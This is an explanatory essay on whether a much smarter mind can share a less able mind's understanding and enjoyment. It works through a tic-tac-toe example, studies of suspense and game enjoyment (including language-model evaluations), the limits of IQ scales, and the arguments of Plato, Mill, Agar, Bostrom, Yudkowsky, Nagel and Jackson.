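# Can a much smarter mind share what a less able mind understands and enjoys?

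## What it means for one mind to share another's point of view

When two minds differ greatly in ability, each may fail to understand the other. The less able mind may be unable to follow the abler one's reasoning, which is the failure most people think of first. The abler mind may no longer see, or may never have seen, what the less able one finds puzzling, frightening or delightful. Philosophers have argued about this at least since John Stuart Mill proposed that only people who know both the higher and the lower pleasures can judge between them. The question is now also a practical one, because AI systems outdo people at many tasks. Would a system that solves a puzzle at once understand what a person enjoys about it? People usually answer by analogy with blindness and deafness, or with two people with very different IQs.

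### A game of noughts and crosses

In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), two players take turns marking the squares of a three-by-three grid, and the first to fill a row, column or diagonal wins. If neither player makes a mistake, the game ends in a draw.

Suppose an adult who knows this plays a six-year-old. The adult puts a cross in the top left corner. The child puts a nought in the top middle, not realising that this is already a losing move. The adult takes the centre and threatens a diagonal. The child spots the threat and blocks it in the bottom right corner, very pleased. Then the adult takes the bottom left corner, threatening both the left column and the other diagonal. Players call this a fork, and the child can block only one of the two lines. Most of the child's fun came from not knowing the result until the fork appeared, whereas the adult knew it after the child's first nought.

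How much of the child's point of view the adult shares depends on what "share" means, and people tend to confuse several meanings.

The adult is good at *prediction*, which means saying correctly what another mind will believe, choose or get wrong, whether or not one shares its experience. Children's mistakes at this game are fairly regular. According to *Tic-Tac-Toe*, a university guide for teachers, three-year-olds often think that both players win if both get three in a row. Beginners overlook the diagonals, and children who have just learned to block may focus so much on blocking that they miss a winning row of their own. Crowley and Siegler (1993) found that children play by rules and add new ones one at a time, and built a computer simulation that played much like the children. An adult who knows which rules a child has learned can often predict the child's next mistake.

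Nobody thinks the simulation ever felt suspense, so prediction doesn't require *knowing what it is like*, which means knowing an experience as the one having it does, in a way no description can convey. The adult probably also has some of this knowledge, having once been six, though the memory may be faint or altered.

The adult has lost *appreciation*, which means finding a thing interesting, beautiful or enjoyable for reasons and with feelings like those of the other mind. The adult may well enjoy the afternoon, but enjoying the child's face when the block goes in is a different pleasure from wondering who will win. Another six-year-old watching over the child's shoulder would be caught up in the suspense but, unlike the adult, couldn't say what mistake was coming.

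Why does the suspense go? The economists Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, proposed a definition that gives an answer. A moment is suspenseful to the extent that one's beliefs about the outcome might be about to change. Write μ for the chance of winning as the player sees it now, and μ(s) for the chance as the player will see it if the next thing to happen is s, which has probability P(s). Then

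suspense = Σ P(s) × (μ(s) − μ)²

If the child puts the chance of winning at 0.5 and expects the next move to either raise it to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1, with equal probability, the suspense is 0.16. The adult, who has seen the fork coming, is certain of the result both before and after the move, so the adult's suspense is zero. On this account, the adult's feelings work the same way as the child's, but the adult has nothing left to find out.

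Something similar seems to hold for fun in general. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented 121 variants of noughts and crosses with different boards and winning rules, and asked 246 people how much fun each would be before they had played any. People expected more fun from games that were balanced, were likely to produce a winner, rewarded thinking over random moves, and lasted a good while without dragging. A formula using only these factors explained 57% of the variation in the games' average ratings, where the most any formula could explain was about 60% because of noise in the ratings.

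By those standards, the ordinary three-by-three game is poor for two adults who know it, since it never produces a winner, but it can still be good for two children. The adult and the child may therefore want the same things from a game and disagree only about whether this one has them. The games that people rated most fun tended to have larger boards, often ten by ten, and an adult could presumably feel the old suspense again when playing on one. People could dispute whether the adult would then be sharing the child's enjoyment or only enjoying something comparable at the adult's own level.

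### Upward and downward understanding

*Downward understanding* is the adult's grasp of what the child thinks, feels or perceives, and *upward understanding* is the child's grasp of what the adult thinks or perceives. We have no reason to expect the two to be equally good or to fail in the same cases.

There is a limit to how well a less able mind can understand a more able one. A child who could predict every move an adult would make in a game could play those moves and be as strong as the adult. A weaker child can still predict that the adult will not lose, and may recognise good play without being able to produce it. Siegler and Crowley, in *Constraints on Learning in Nonprivileged Domains*, showed forks to nine-year-olds who did not yet use them, and the children judged the strategy smarter than their own habit of winning when they could and blocking when they had to.

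In principle, an adult predicting a child faces no such barrier, because the adult knows every rule the child knows and more. The difficulty is working out which rules the child lacks and then reasoning without them.

### Where the gap comes from

A mind may fall short of another because it lacks a sense, lacks knowledge, or is less able to reason. The everyday analogies mix these limits up, though a mind can have any one of them without the others.

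A person blind from birth has never had the experience of seeing red, and learning about optics does not seem to supply it. (Philosophers' standard example of a missing sense is Thomas Nagel's bat, which finds its way by echoes, as humans cannot.) But blindness need not be a disadvantage at noughts and crosses, which can be played without a grid. Two players take turns naming numbers from 1 to 9, never repeating one, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because, when the numbers are arranged in a magic square, the winning triples are exactly the eight lines of the grid. Someone who has never seen a grid can therefore know everything about the game, reason about it as well as anyone, and feel all of its suspense.

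Missing knowledge is easiest to isolate by experiment. Li, Bramley and Gureckis (2019), in *The critical moment is coming*, had 263 people play a card game based on Blackjack and rate their suspense from 1 to 5 before each draw. Some learned that they would lose as soon as their running total reached a limit, and others that only the final total counted. The experimenters had secretly fixed the cards so that both groups saw the same sequences, and they assigned people at random, so the groups should not have differed in eyesight or intellect. The groups knew different rules, and they felt suspense at different moments. The differences between their ratings correlated at 0.80 with those that Ely and colleagues' formula predicted.

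A version of the formula that uses the size of the change in belief, without squaring it, fitted people's ratings better. Danger may also matter in itself. Li and colleagues included two games in which no card could affect the result. People gave the lowest possible rating 72% of the time in one, but only 53% of the time in the other, where the total stayed close to the limit and the player went on to lose. Neither result changes the main finding that the same events feel different to people who know different things about them.

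The game study by Collins and colleagues also covers the case where people have less power to reason but lack no sense or rule. The researchers gave another 238 people the full rules of the new games and asked how likely the first player was to win and how likely a draw was. Of the computer players they compared, the one whose estimates came closest to people's looked only one move ahead and simulated about six games before answering. Its estimates accounted for 81% of the variation in people's average judgments, about as much as the noise allowed. A player that searched about five moves ahead accounted for only 65%, although its estimates were much more accurate. That stronger player also had a better method of judging positions, which is arguably a kind of knowledge, but changing the depth of search alone also made the match with people worse.

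Even so, this measures how much reasoning people did, and they might have done more for a large enough prize. The same doubt applies to children. Earlier studies found that properly strategic play starts at about age seven, but *The determinants of strategic thinking in preschool children* presents evidence that younger children may have the capacity without always using it.

The sources of the gap between two minds matter because they have different remedies. In an afternoon, a child can memorise a short list of rules that is enough to avoid losing at noughts and crosses. The child then closes most of the gap with an adult without becoming cleverer, and will probably find the game duller. But an afternoon of coaching can't give anyone a new sense or the ability to search five moves deep on a ten-by-ten board.

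### What an IQ score measures

People who compare humans and advanced AI to two people of very different intelligence often express the gap in IQ points. An IQ score ranks a person's test performance against other people of the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. They also fit the scores to a bell curve, so each score corresponds to a specific percentage of people who score lower.

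| IQ | Standard deviations above average | Percentile | People who score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50th | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 84th | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 98th | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 99.9th | 1 in 740 |

Each step in the table is 15 points, but each higher step takes a person past fewer people. Someone who goes from 100 to 115 passes 34 people in every hundred, from 115 to 130 about 14, and from 130 to 145 only 2.

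None of these figures is an amount of intelligence. The psychologist Haier (2014) points out in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* that someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30% smarter than someone with an IQ of 100. Percentage comparisons need a ratio scale, which nobody has built for intelligence. On a ratio scale, such as length or weight, zero means none of the quantity and 100 units are twice 50.

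IQ scales have no true zero, so the ratio between two scores depends on how the test makers chose to number the scale. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 140 is twice a score of 70. If the average were 500 and the standard deviation 100, the same two people would score about 767 and 300, and the higher score would be more than two and a half times the lower. Their performance and rank would be the same on both scales, so the ratio cannot show that one person is twice as intelligent as the other.

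IQ scores don't support ratios, and experts disagree about whether they do more than rank people. Haier calls IQ an interval scale, which would normally mean that equal gaps in score stand for equal differences in intelligence, but he also warns that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as one from 133 to 136. Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018), in *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, take the stricter view that the scores give a ranking at best. According to *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, Binet, who devised the first widely used intelligence test, already knew that his scale did not strictly measure intelligence, but thought it was as good as a measure for practical purposes. He may have been right when the purpose was placing schoolchildren.

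The scale is much less help for very large gaps. It compares people of the same age, so it does not even describe the gap between the adult and the child playing noughts and crosses. The child may have an IQ of 130 and the adult 95, and the adult still wins. The scale also has too few people to compare at the top. On the bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would score 200, but the world has only some eight billion people, so giving an AI system an IQ of 200 ranks it against a population much larger than the one that exists.

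### Language models and the question of experience

Much of the evidence about machines comes from *language models*, AI systems that developers train to predict text. Given the start of a passage, a model produces a likely continuation, a small piece at a time. Developers first train a model on enormous quantities of writing, much of it from the web. They then usually train it further to be correct and helpful, partly by using people's judgments about which answers they prefer. Many models now also work through a problem in writing before they answer.

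In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked several of these models the same questions about the 121 invented games that people had answered. They could estimate the result of perfect play for 78 of the games. People's judgments accounted for 62% of the variation in those results, those of OpenAI's o3 for 71%, and those of its successor GPT-5 for 82%. But GPT-5's answers agreed less closely than o3's with those of the people, who were beginners at the games.

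This result does not show that GPT-5 was unable to describe what beginners think. The instructions asked about players who play "reasonably", not for a beginner's opinion, and GPT-5 may just have interpreted that word more strictly. When the researchers changed it to "optimally", o3's answers moved close to perfect play, while GPT-5's hardly improved, as if it had already been assuming near-perfect players. That would be a poor default for anyone who wants to know what beginners think.

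All of this concerns prediction. We don't know whether any AI system has experiences, and until we do, nobody can test whether a machine knows what a child's suspense is like or enjoys a game. Collins and colleagues asked the models how much fun each game would be. The answers matched people's unevenly, and those of more advanced models were not reliably closer. Even a perfect match would not have shown that the models enjoy games, because the formula built from balance, reward for thinking and length also came close to people's ratings, and nobody thinks the formula enjoys games.

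## Philosophical arguments about who can judge simpler pleasures

The oldest argument that abler people share the pleasures of less able people is that abler people have already had those pleasures. Plato makes this argument in Book IX of *The Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, where Socrates asks which kind of person has the most pleasant life.

Plato's Socrates sorts people into lovers of wisdom, lovers of honour and lovers of gain, and says each will praise his own life and criticise the other two. The lover of gain sees no point in learning that doesn't pay, and the lover of honour sees none in learning that brings no distinction. A vote would settle nothing, so Socrates looks for the best judge, and decides that a judge needs experience, intelligence and skill in reasoning.

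The philosopher has the widest experience. Everyone knows the pleasures of gain from childhood, and anyone who succeeds at something experiences honour, but a lover of gain may never have experienced the pleasure of learning. The philosopher is also practised in using intelligence and reasoning. So the philosopher's judgement counts, and the philosopher ranks the life of learning first, honour second and gain last.

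But having enjoyed a pleasure in childhood is weak evidence that someone can judge it. A boy pleased with a coin has not felt what a merchant feels on closing the biggest deal of his life. If such slight experience is enough, then a merchant who once enjoyed solving a riddle has also experienced the pleasure of learning, and the philosopher has less of an advantage as a judge.

Plato also does not suppose that the philosopher still enjoys the other pleasures much. Shortly before the contest, Socrates says that the philosopher calls them "necessary" because he would do without them if he could. Plato's best judge of money-making is therefore a man who remembers some of its pleasure and no longer wants it. He may be able to predict what a merchant will do, but he doesn't appreciate making money as the merchant does.

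### Mill's argument in five steps

Mill (1861), in *Utilitarianism*, gave a new version of the argument to answer critics who called his philosophy fit only for pigs. He held that only pleasure and freedom from pain are desirable as ends, which seemed to imply that a contented pig lives as well as a philosopher. He replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, and that people who know both of two pleasures should judge which is better. He wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that a fool who disagrees does so because he knows only one side of the question, while Socrates knows both.

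Written out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Of two pleasures, the better is the one that all or nearly all people prefer if they know both and can enjoy both.
2. People like Socrates know the fool's pleasures as well as those of the intellect, and can enjoy both.
3. The fool knows only the fool's own pleasures.
4. People like Socrates strongly prefer the pleasures of the intellect, and wouldn't give them up for any amount of the fool's, even though a life of the intellect brings more discontent.
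5. So the pleasures of the intellect are better, and the fool's disagreement doesn't count.

Mill wanted to establish which pleasures are better. Premise 2 is the part of his argument relevant to whether an abler mind shares a less able one's enjoyment, and he mostly takes it for granted.

Premise 1 is plausible, since people often misjudge conditions they have never been in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relies on a similar principle to argue for human enhancement in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). He points out that healthy 90-year-olds are better placed than 20-year-olds to say whether a 91st year is worth having. But he also notes that experience can distort judgment. If fear of death is irrational, the people closest to death may be the worst judges of what another year is worth.

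Premise 3 is too strong for most human cases, because even people with little talent for mathematics have usually enjoyed solving a puzzle at some point. The premise is more plausible if we replace the fool with a pig, as Mill does in the same passage, but then premise 2 is harder to defend. Socrates has enjoyed eating, but since he has never been a pig, he can't check that his enjoyment was like the pig's.

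Mill thought premise 4 beyond question, as Gibbs (1986) notes in restating the argument. Mill's main support for it is that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool is more satisfied with life. This is probably true, but Mill attributes the refusal largely to a sense of dignity, and someone might refuse for that reason without having compared the pleasures. Bostrom adds that people who develop a great ability may be those who wanted it most, in which case their later preference reflects their original taste rather than anything they learned.

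Even if premise 4 is true, it doesn't support premise 2. Socrates would prefer philosophy to the fool's games if he enjoyed both but enjoyed philosophy more, and also if he no longer enjoyed the games at all. We should expect a strong preference for the higher pleasure in either case, so we can't infer from it whether the judge still enjoys the lower one.

Mill requires judges who are still "equally capable of appreciating and enjoying" both kinds of pleasure, a much stricter standard than Plato's, which is to have tasted the simpler pleasures in childhood. It is doubtful that Socrates, as Mill describes him, meets Mill's standard. Mill says that a being with a low capacity for enjoyment has the best chance of satisfying it fully, while a highly endowed being will always feel that any happiness within reach is imperfect. So Socrates will notice what is missing at the fool's party, and on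 Mill's account he probably can't have the pleasure of the fool's plain contentment.

### Capacities for enjoyment that die

Mill considers the many people who start life enthusiastic about everything noble but become lazy and selfish as they get older. They are a problem for his appeal to the judgment of people who have known both kinds of pleasure, because they have known both and seem to have chosen the lower.

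Mill answers that these people didn't choose the lower pleasures over the higher ones, because they had already lost the ability to enjoy the higher ones. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which in most young people soon dies if their work and company don't keep it alive. Someone who loved poetry at twenty but feels nothing when reading it at fifty is therefore not qualified to judge whether poetry is a better pleasure than beer.

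If that rule is right, it should apply in both directions. An adult who can no longer get absorbed in noughts and crosses is no better placed to judge the child's game than the fifty-year-old is to judge poetry, because both remember a pleasure they can't feel now. Mill doesn't discuss this case. His closest remark is that many people have tried and failed to combine the two kinds of pleasure, which suggests that he thought it hard to keep both.

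A defender of Mill could reply that the capacity for higher pleasures needs upkeep, unlike the capacity for lower ones. This seems right for the pleasures of the body. People get hungry every day whatever they have been reading, and learning doesn't make a warm bath less pleasant.

But many simple pleasures depend on something the person doesn't know or can't yet do, such as watching a conjuring trick, reading a detective story for the first time, or waiting to see who will win. Learning destroys these pleasures, and they are harder to get back than the ones Mill worried about. Someone who has stopped reading poetry can take it up again and may find the feeling returning, but an adult can't unlearn something by practising.

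Mill ranked the pleasures of the intellect above those of the body, and he was probably right that Socrates can still enjoy the fool's dinner. Oddly for Mill, the pleasures Socrates is most likely to have lost are the fool's *intellectual* ones, such as puzzling over a riddle all evening or being surprised by a plot twist that Socrates would see coming.

### Judges whose values have changed

People can also lose a pleasure because they stop caring about it, even if they have learned nothing that spoils it. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses experiences that both teach a person something they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they want. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

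Paul's best-known imaginary example is becoming a vampire. In it, all your friends have become vampires, and they tell you that they love it and would never go back. They have been both human and vampire, but they judge with a vampire's tastes, while you have to decide with a human's. Paul uses the example to ask how anyone could make such a choice rationally. It also raises a problem for Mill's judge, who can live each life only in turn and judges with the preferences of the later one. The vampires may remember perfectly well what they used to enjoy about sunbathing but no longer want it.

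Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who opposes extreme enhancement of human abilities, uses a related idea. In *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job* (2017), he and his co-author count a change as transformative if it significantly alters the value people place on their experiences or achievements. In an earlier book, *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he illustrates the idea with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take people over in their sleep. The victims keep all their personal memories but lose their capacity for love and ambition, and then tell everyone else how much better life is.

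A reviewer of the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* was unimpressed by the comparison. The reviewer suggests that Romans may have seen the early Christians in much the same way, and that southern segregationists may have seen the civil rights movement that way too. People who dislike a change in values tend to think that something has taken over the minds of those who welcome it. This is a fair objection to treating every such change as a loss. But people who convert to better values also stop caring about some of what they used to care about, so the objection gives no reason to expect that the changed person will still share the old enjoyment.

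### Agar on chess and Jane Austen

Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or close to what is possible for humans now. He rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) quotes both definitions and Agar's examples of capacities that radical enhancement would far exceed: Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and Jeanne Calment's 122-year life.

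In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argued from a view he calls species-relativism, which holds that experiences rightly valued by members of one species may have no value for members of another. He thinks that radically enhanced people would probably no longer be human, so they might place no value on much of what humans live for. Danaher (2011) observes in *The Species-Relativist Argument* that this reasoning depends heavily on the boundary between species. Blackford doubts that the boundary can support the argument. People disagree so much about what matters that there may be few values all humans share, and one widespread human trait seems to be impatience with human limits.

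*Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (Danaher, 2014) describes a more psychological argument from Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement*. Agar asks why people still follow human chess when computers play so much better. He answers that an activity interests us when we can imagine, more or less accurately, doing it ourselves. We do this by reproducing something like the other person's thinking in our own heads. A modest club player can read former world champion Garry Kasparov's notes on a game and partly follow his thinking. Nobody can do the same with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, because it examined 200 million positions a second.

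This argument explains why humans lose interest in superhuman play, but not why a superhuman player would lose interest in human play. Agar also says that fans can follow Kasparov partly because he was presumably once a young player at about their level. If this shared past makes the connection possible, it should also help Kasparov understand his fans. A radically enhanced human would have such a past, unlike Deep Blue, which was never a human beginner.

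Danaher's first objection is that Agar has explained what people happen to find interesting, which doesn't show what is worth doing. His second is to Agar's suggestion that we couldn't engage with a runner whose blood carried enough extra oxygen for a sprint of a quarter of an hour or more. Danaher finds that runner easy to imagine, since he knows what sprinting and running for a long time are like and only has to combine them. He agrees with Agar about Deep Blue.

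The contrast suggests that it is easier to imagine lacking some abilities than others. The enhanced runner has been tired before, and so could presumably imagine getting tired sooner. A strong chess player who tries to imagine a beginner's view has to leave out a threat that is now obvious, which seems much harder than imagining more or less of a familiar feeling.

Agar (2014) states his worry about downward understanding most plainly in a reply to Danaher, *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*. He writes that many of the experiences and achievements that matter most to people assume human-level abilities. People care about Jane Austen's novels because of what they learn from them about human beings. A mind far beyond the human level might judge someone's lifelong passion for Austen, or love for a husband or wife, to be worthless. *Weak transhumanism*, a paper on moderate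 enhancement, describes a similar fear that enhanced people might find their own earlier experiences and achievements "boring and irrelevant".

Agar argues that ordinary humans can reject the enhanced judge's authority, though he doesn't say the judge would be mistaken. He sees nothing objectively inferior in being posthuman, or in being a chimpanzee. Children who want to grow up have reason to defer to the adults they will become, which is partly why parents don't let eight-year-olds marry or join the army. Adults who don't expect to be enhanced have no such future self to defer to. If Agar is right, Mill's first premise is false, or at least not true for everyone, because a judge who has experienced both kinds of life may still have no authority over people who intend to keep the one they have.

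Agar's only support for the idea that an enhanced reader would stop caring about Austen is that her novels are about human life. Many people care about animals whose lives are much simpler than their own, though very few take the kind of interest in them that they take in Austen's novels.

### Bostrom's listener

Bostrom answered a version of this worry before Agar's two books came out. As he describes it, humanity's cultural treasures might lose their appeal for people far more capable than those who made them, and challenges that once seemed interesting might become trivial.

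He replies that it isn't clear why the ability to appreciate complex things should stop anyone from appreciating simple ones. Someone who has learned to like Schoenberg, whose music many listeners find difficult, may still delight in folk songs and even birdsong. A lover of Cézanne's paintings can still enjoy a sunrise. If posthumans did lose some simple pleasures, they could create new art and take on harder challenges. The reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* similarly suggests that descendants too brilliant to be interested in today's mathematics would presumably find problems that suited them.

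New art and harder problems are a good answer for someone deciding whether to become posthuman. They don't help someone who stays human and wonders whether a posthuman friend will still see the point of a favourite novel, because that person needs the first half of the reply to be true.

This is probably true of Bostrom's examples. People can enjoy a folk song even if they can follow more complex music, and the pleasure of birdsong doesn't depend on wondering how it will end. A book of easy crosswords would have been a harder case, because enjoying it may depend on finding the puzzles challenging.

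Bostrom's picture of a posthuman life is also less reassuring than his reply. In the early stages, the person still finds gossip magazines amusing, though in a different way. Instead of spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, the person now discusses weightier subjects with new ones. By the age of 170, the person listens to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak, the bland recorded music played in shops and lifts. Bostrom means this to show how good the new music is, but people who love Mozart don't generally delight in bad Muzak. If the comparison holds, it is hard to see why the 170-year-old would still delight in Mozart.

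Bostrom makes a more promising suggestion elsewhere in the essay, where he lists conditions under which someone could become posthuman and most clearly remain the same person. One condition is that the new capacities don't prevent the person from using the old ones from time to time. Occasional use is roughly what Mill's tender plant needs to survive. It might preserve a taste for football, but it can't do much for pleasures that ended because the person found out the answer.

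### Games that a growing mind uses up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, discusses simpler pleasures in *Complex Novelty* (2008). He begins with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer is a mind running on a computer, and software changes his interests at random intervals. He has written comic operas and proved theorems in group theory. He now makes table legs, 162,329 of them so far, and can imagine nothing more satisfying.

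Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, and asks whether a mind with unlimited time would end up with nothing better to do. He worries that learning, though fun, leaves less fun to be had later. People who solve a Rubik's Cube without help discover some deep ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest in place. Solving a second scrambled cube may still be fun, but they can't make the same discovery again. Even a larger cube, with four squares to a side, won't be as strange and new as the first.

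The problems that are fun for a mind lie between the trivial and the impossible. As the mind grows, some problems become too easy while others come within reach. A chimpanzee can't understand a Rubik's Cube at all, though Yudkowsky notes that chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a human. So although cleverer minds learn faster and should get through each game sooner, they don't necessarily have less fun in total.

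Yudkowsky thinks that as a mind grows, many more problems become fun for it than stop being fun. The number of problems a mind of size N can represent grows like 2^N. Even if the number of fun problems grew only like N², a mind twice the size would have four times as many. He thinks even this slower growth would leave far more fun than anyone could use up before moving on to a larger mind.

These figures measure how much fun each mind has, but not how much of it two minds have in common. If the easy end of the range moves up as well as the hard end, a mind that grows far enough will find every game that challenges a human trivial. It could have vastly more fun than we do but enjoy none of the same things. Yudkowsky partly accepts this, and expects that leaving old challenges behind, most of them untried, would be one of the sad things about getting smarter.

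Novelty isn't the only thing people enjoy, however. A commenter on *Complex Novelty* asked whether Yudkowsky wouldn't want to carve at least four table legs, so as to have a table. The game designer Raph Koster has a theory of fun close to Yudkowsky's. In slides from a talk, *Austin Game Conference 2003 Keynote Theory of Fun*, Koster (2003) describes people as pattern-matching machines who usually get bored with a pattern once they grasp it, and give up in frustration if they can't find one. He calls tic-tac-toe child's play because its patterns are too easy to see. But he also says that once we see a pattern, "we delight in tracing it". Yudkowsky agrees that solving yet another cube might be fun or even relaxing. But someone who solves a cube to relax doesn't enjoy it in the same way as someone who has no idea whether it can be solved.

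### Whether it is the same enjoyment

Everyday life seems to offer many counterexamples to this pessimism. Parents play with their children for hours, and professional musicians sing folk songs. These people may share the simpler enjoyment or have a different one of their own. To help decide which, we can imagine changing the game or the song and ask whose pleasure would change.

A father laughs at his daughter's joke about a chicken. If the joke were much worse but made her laugh just as hard, her friends would enjoy it less, but he probably wouldn't, because he was enjoying her laughter rather than the joke. His pleasure is real, and it may be worth more to him than a good joke would be, but it is different from the children's. If the tune of a folk song were replaced with a duller one, however, a trained musician and a villager would both be disappointed. The musician may hear things in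 the tune that the villager doesn't, but at least part of what they enjoy seems to be the same.

In a game of pure chance such as snakes and ladders, a die decides every move, so an adult knows no more about the next turn than a child does. If suspense depended only on how far one's beliefs might change, as in the formula of Ely and colleagues, both players would feel the same amount. Yet most adults are bored by the third game. Their boredom can't come from knowing the outcome in advance. They may care less about reaching the last square, or miss having anything to think about. Bostrom recommends harder games, which would help players who are bored because they know too much. But a harder version of snakes and ladders, if one existed, wouldn't help someone who has stopped caring about winning.

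A smarter mind might also limit itself on purpose. Strong chess players do this in a small way when they start without a queen against a weaker opponent, which may leave both players unsure who will win. But the stronger player is enjoying the problem of winning without a queen, and the weaker player has a different problem. Trying not to think ahead works less well, because a player can't choose to forget a fork they have noticed.

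With enough control over its own workings, a mind could change what it enjoys, as Peer does. Yudkowsky objects that one might as well alter oneself to get pleasure from tic-tac-toe, and that neither is a worthy use of a human-level intelligence. Many people will agree, but this is an objection to making the change and doesn't show that the change would fail. Peer is a weak example of sharing, though, because only his interests have been adjusted. Even if he and an apprentice carpenter felt the same pleasure in making table legs, they would feel it for different reasons. The apprentice enjoys the work partly because the tenth leg comes out better than the first, while Peer enjoys it because of a setting.

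A mind that gave up its extra knowledge and ability for an afternoon would do better, because it would be puzzled by the same things as the child and pleased for the same reasons. But during that afternoon, nobody abler than a child would be enjoying the game. Once its ability returned, the mind would have to rely on its memory of enjoying the game, much as Plato's philosopher relies on memories of simpler pleasures.

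If we understand other people by running some of their thinking in our own heads, as Agar suggests, a large enough mind might run all of a child's thinking in one part of itself and keep its own knowledge in another. It isn't obvious whether that mind would feel the child's suspense itself or only contain a child who felt it.

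## Philosophical arguments about knowing a mind unlike one's own

People can't run all of another creature's thinking in their own heads. To know what its experience is like, they have to imagine it by drawing only on their own experience. Nagel (1974) argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* that this is sometimes not enough.

### Nagel's bat

Nagel defines an organism as conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. He assumes that bats are conscious because they are mammals. But most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, judging the distance, size, shape and movement of things from the echoes of their own rapid, high-pitched shrieks. No human sense works this way, so we have no reason to suppose that sonar feels like anything we can experience or imagine.

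Nagel argues that if he imagines having webbed arms and poor eyesight, and spending the day upside down in an attic, he learns only what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. He can imagine adding to his present experience or removing parts of it, but he is still working with human experience.

Nagel allows that we can know something about a bat's experience. Bats presumably feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust. In a footnote he says that some blind people detect nearby objects by making clicks or tapping a cane, and that anyone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine a bat's much finer sonar. The more another creature differs from us, the rougher our idea of its experience will be.

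Nagel thought the same problem arises between people. He writes that the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth is not accessible to him, and that his is presumably not accessible to that person. He also says that we can't imagine another's experience by taking things away from our own, so on his view having more senses doesn't give the advantage many readers would expect.

Scientific knowledge of a mind doesn't by itself reveal what its experiences are like. Nagel says intelligent bats or Martians might learn more about the human brain than we ever will. Such a Martian might predict which film would make someone cry without knowing what it is like to be moved by a film, or even to see one.

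The bat is an imperfect model for a gap in ability, though. We are more intelligent than bats, but we can't know their experience because they have a sense we lack. Nagel's argument shows that a large enough difference between minds is an obstacle to knowing another's experience, but not that a difference in intelligence creates this obstacle.

Nagel ends by proposing that we develop concepts that would describe experiences to beings who can't have them. We might start by trying to explain seeing to a person blind from birth. He says comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" are little use, but the structure of an experience may be easier to convey, such as the fact that orange looks closer to red than to green. He expects that something would always be left out.

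### What Mary learns

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson tried to show what physical facts leave out. He imagines Mary, a brilliant scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and learned about the world from black-and-white books and television. She knows every physical fact about light, eyes and brains, including everything that happens in people when they see red. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

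Jackson argued that Mary learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical. *Bringing Mind to Matter*, a New Atlantis article on Nagel's philosophy, notes that some philosophers deny that she gains any new knowledge.

David Lewis gave the best-known reply of this kind in *What Experience Teaches* (1988). He agreed that Mary gains something, but said she gains abilities rather than a fact. She can now remember seeing red, imagine it, and recognise it. Similarly, someone who has read every book about cycling gains something when they first stay upright on a bicycle, but people don't conclude that the books left out a fact.

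Critics have looked for cases where someone has the knowledge but lacks the abilities. A person with no visual imagination can look at a tomato and know what seeing red is like at that moment, but can't imagine it afterwards. Most people can look at one exact shade on a paint chart and know how it looks, but an hour later they couldn't tell it from the shade next to it. These cases make it hard to believe that knowing what an experience is like consists only of Lewis's three abilities, though the abilities may still be most of what people want when they ask to understand someone else's experience.

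Lewis and Jackson disagree less about understanding other minds than it seems. Lewis thought that experience is the best teacher, but that sufficiently precise brain surgery could in principle give Mary the same abilities. Nagasawa (2003) points out in *Divine Omniscience and Experience* that Jackson accepted something similar. Jackson thought someone could know what seeing red is like without having seen it, by somehow acquiring the memory traces that seeing it would have left. If they are right, a mind that could alter itself precisely enough could learn what it is like to be a bat or a human without having lived as one.

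### Never having seen colour

Mary goes from having less experience to having more, but the case can also be reversed. Suppose someone who has always seen in colour learns every fact about people who never have. Would this person have anything left to find out?

Closing one's eyes is a misleading way to imagine being blind from birth. A sighted person with closed eyes sees darkness, and knows it as the opposite of light. Someone blind from birth presumably doesn't see darkness at all, just as sighted people don't see darkness behind their own heads.

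A blind person who has always judged the size of a room by its echo, and recognised friends by their footsteps, has had experiences that most sighted people haven't. So it is also wrong to think of a blind person's experience as a sighted person's with a piece missing. A person with fewer senses has something to teach a person with more, and Nagel was probably right that neither has full access to the other's experience.

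Although Mary has lived both with and without colour, she has to rely on memory to judge what life without it was like. If she goes back to her room, the grey walls may look drab, which they can't have done when she had nothing brighter to compare them with. A sighted person watching a black-and-white film has the same difficulty.

A better method is to look for a limit of one's own that resembles the other person's. Humans can't see ultraviolet light, as bees can, so every reader knows what it is like never to have seen a certain kind of colour, and it doesn't feel like anything is missing. An adult who reads English can't look at an English page and see only shapes, but can get some idea of how that page looks to a small child by looking at a page of Georgian.

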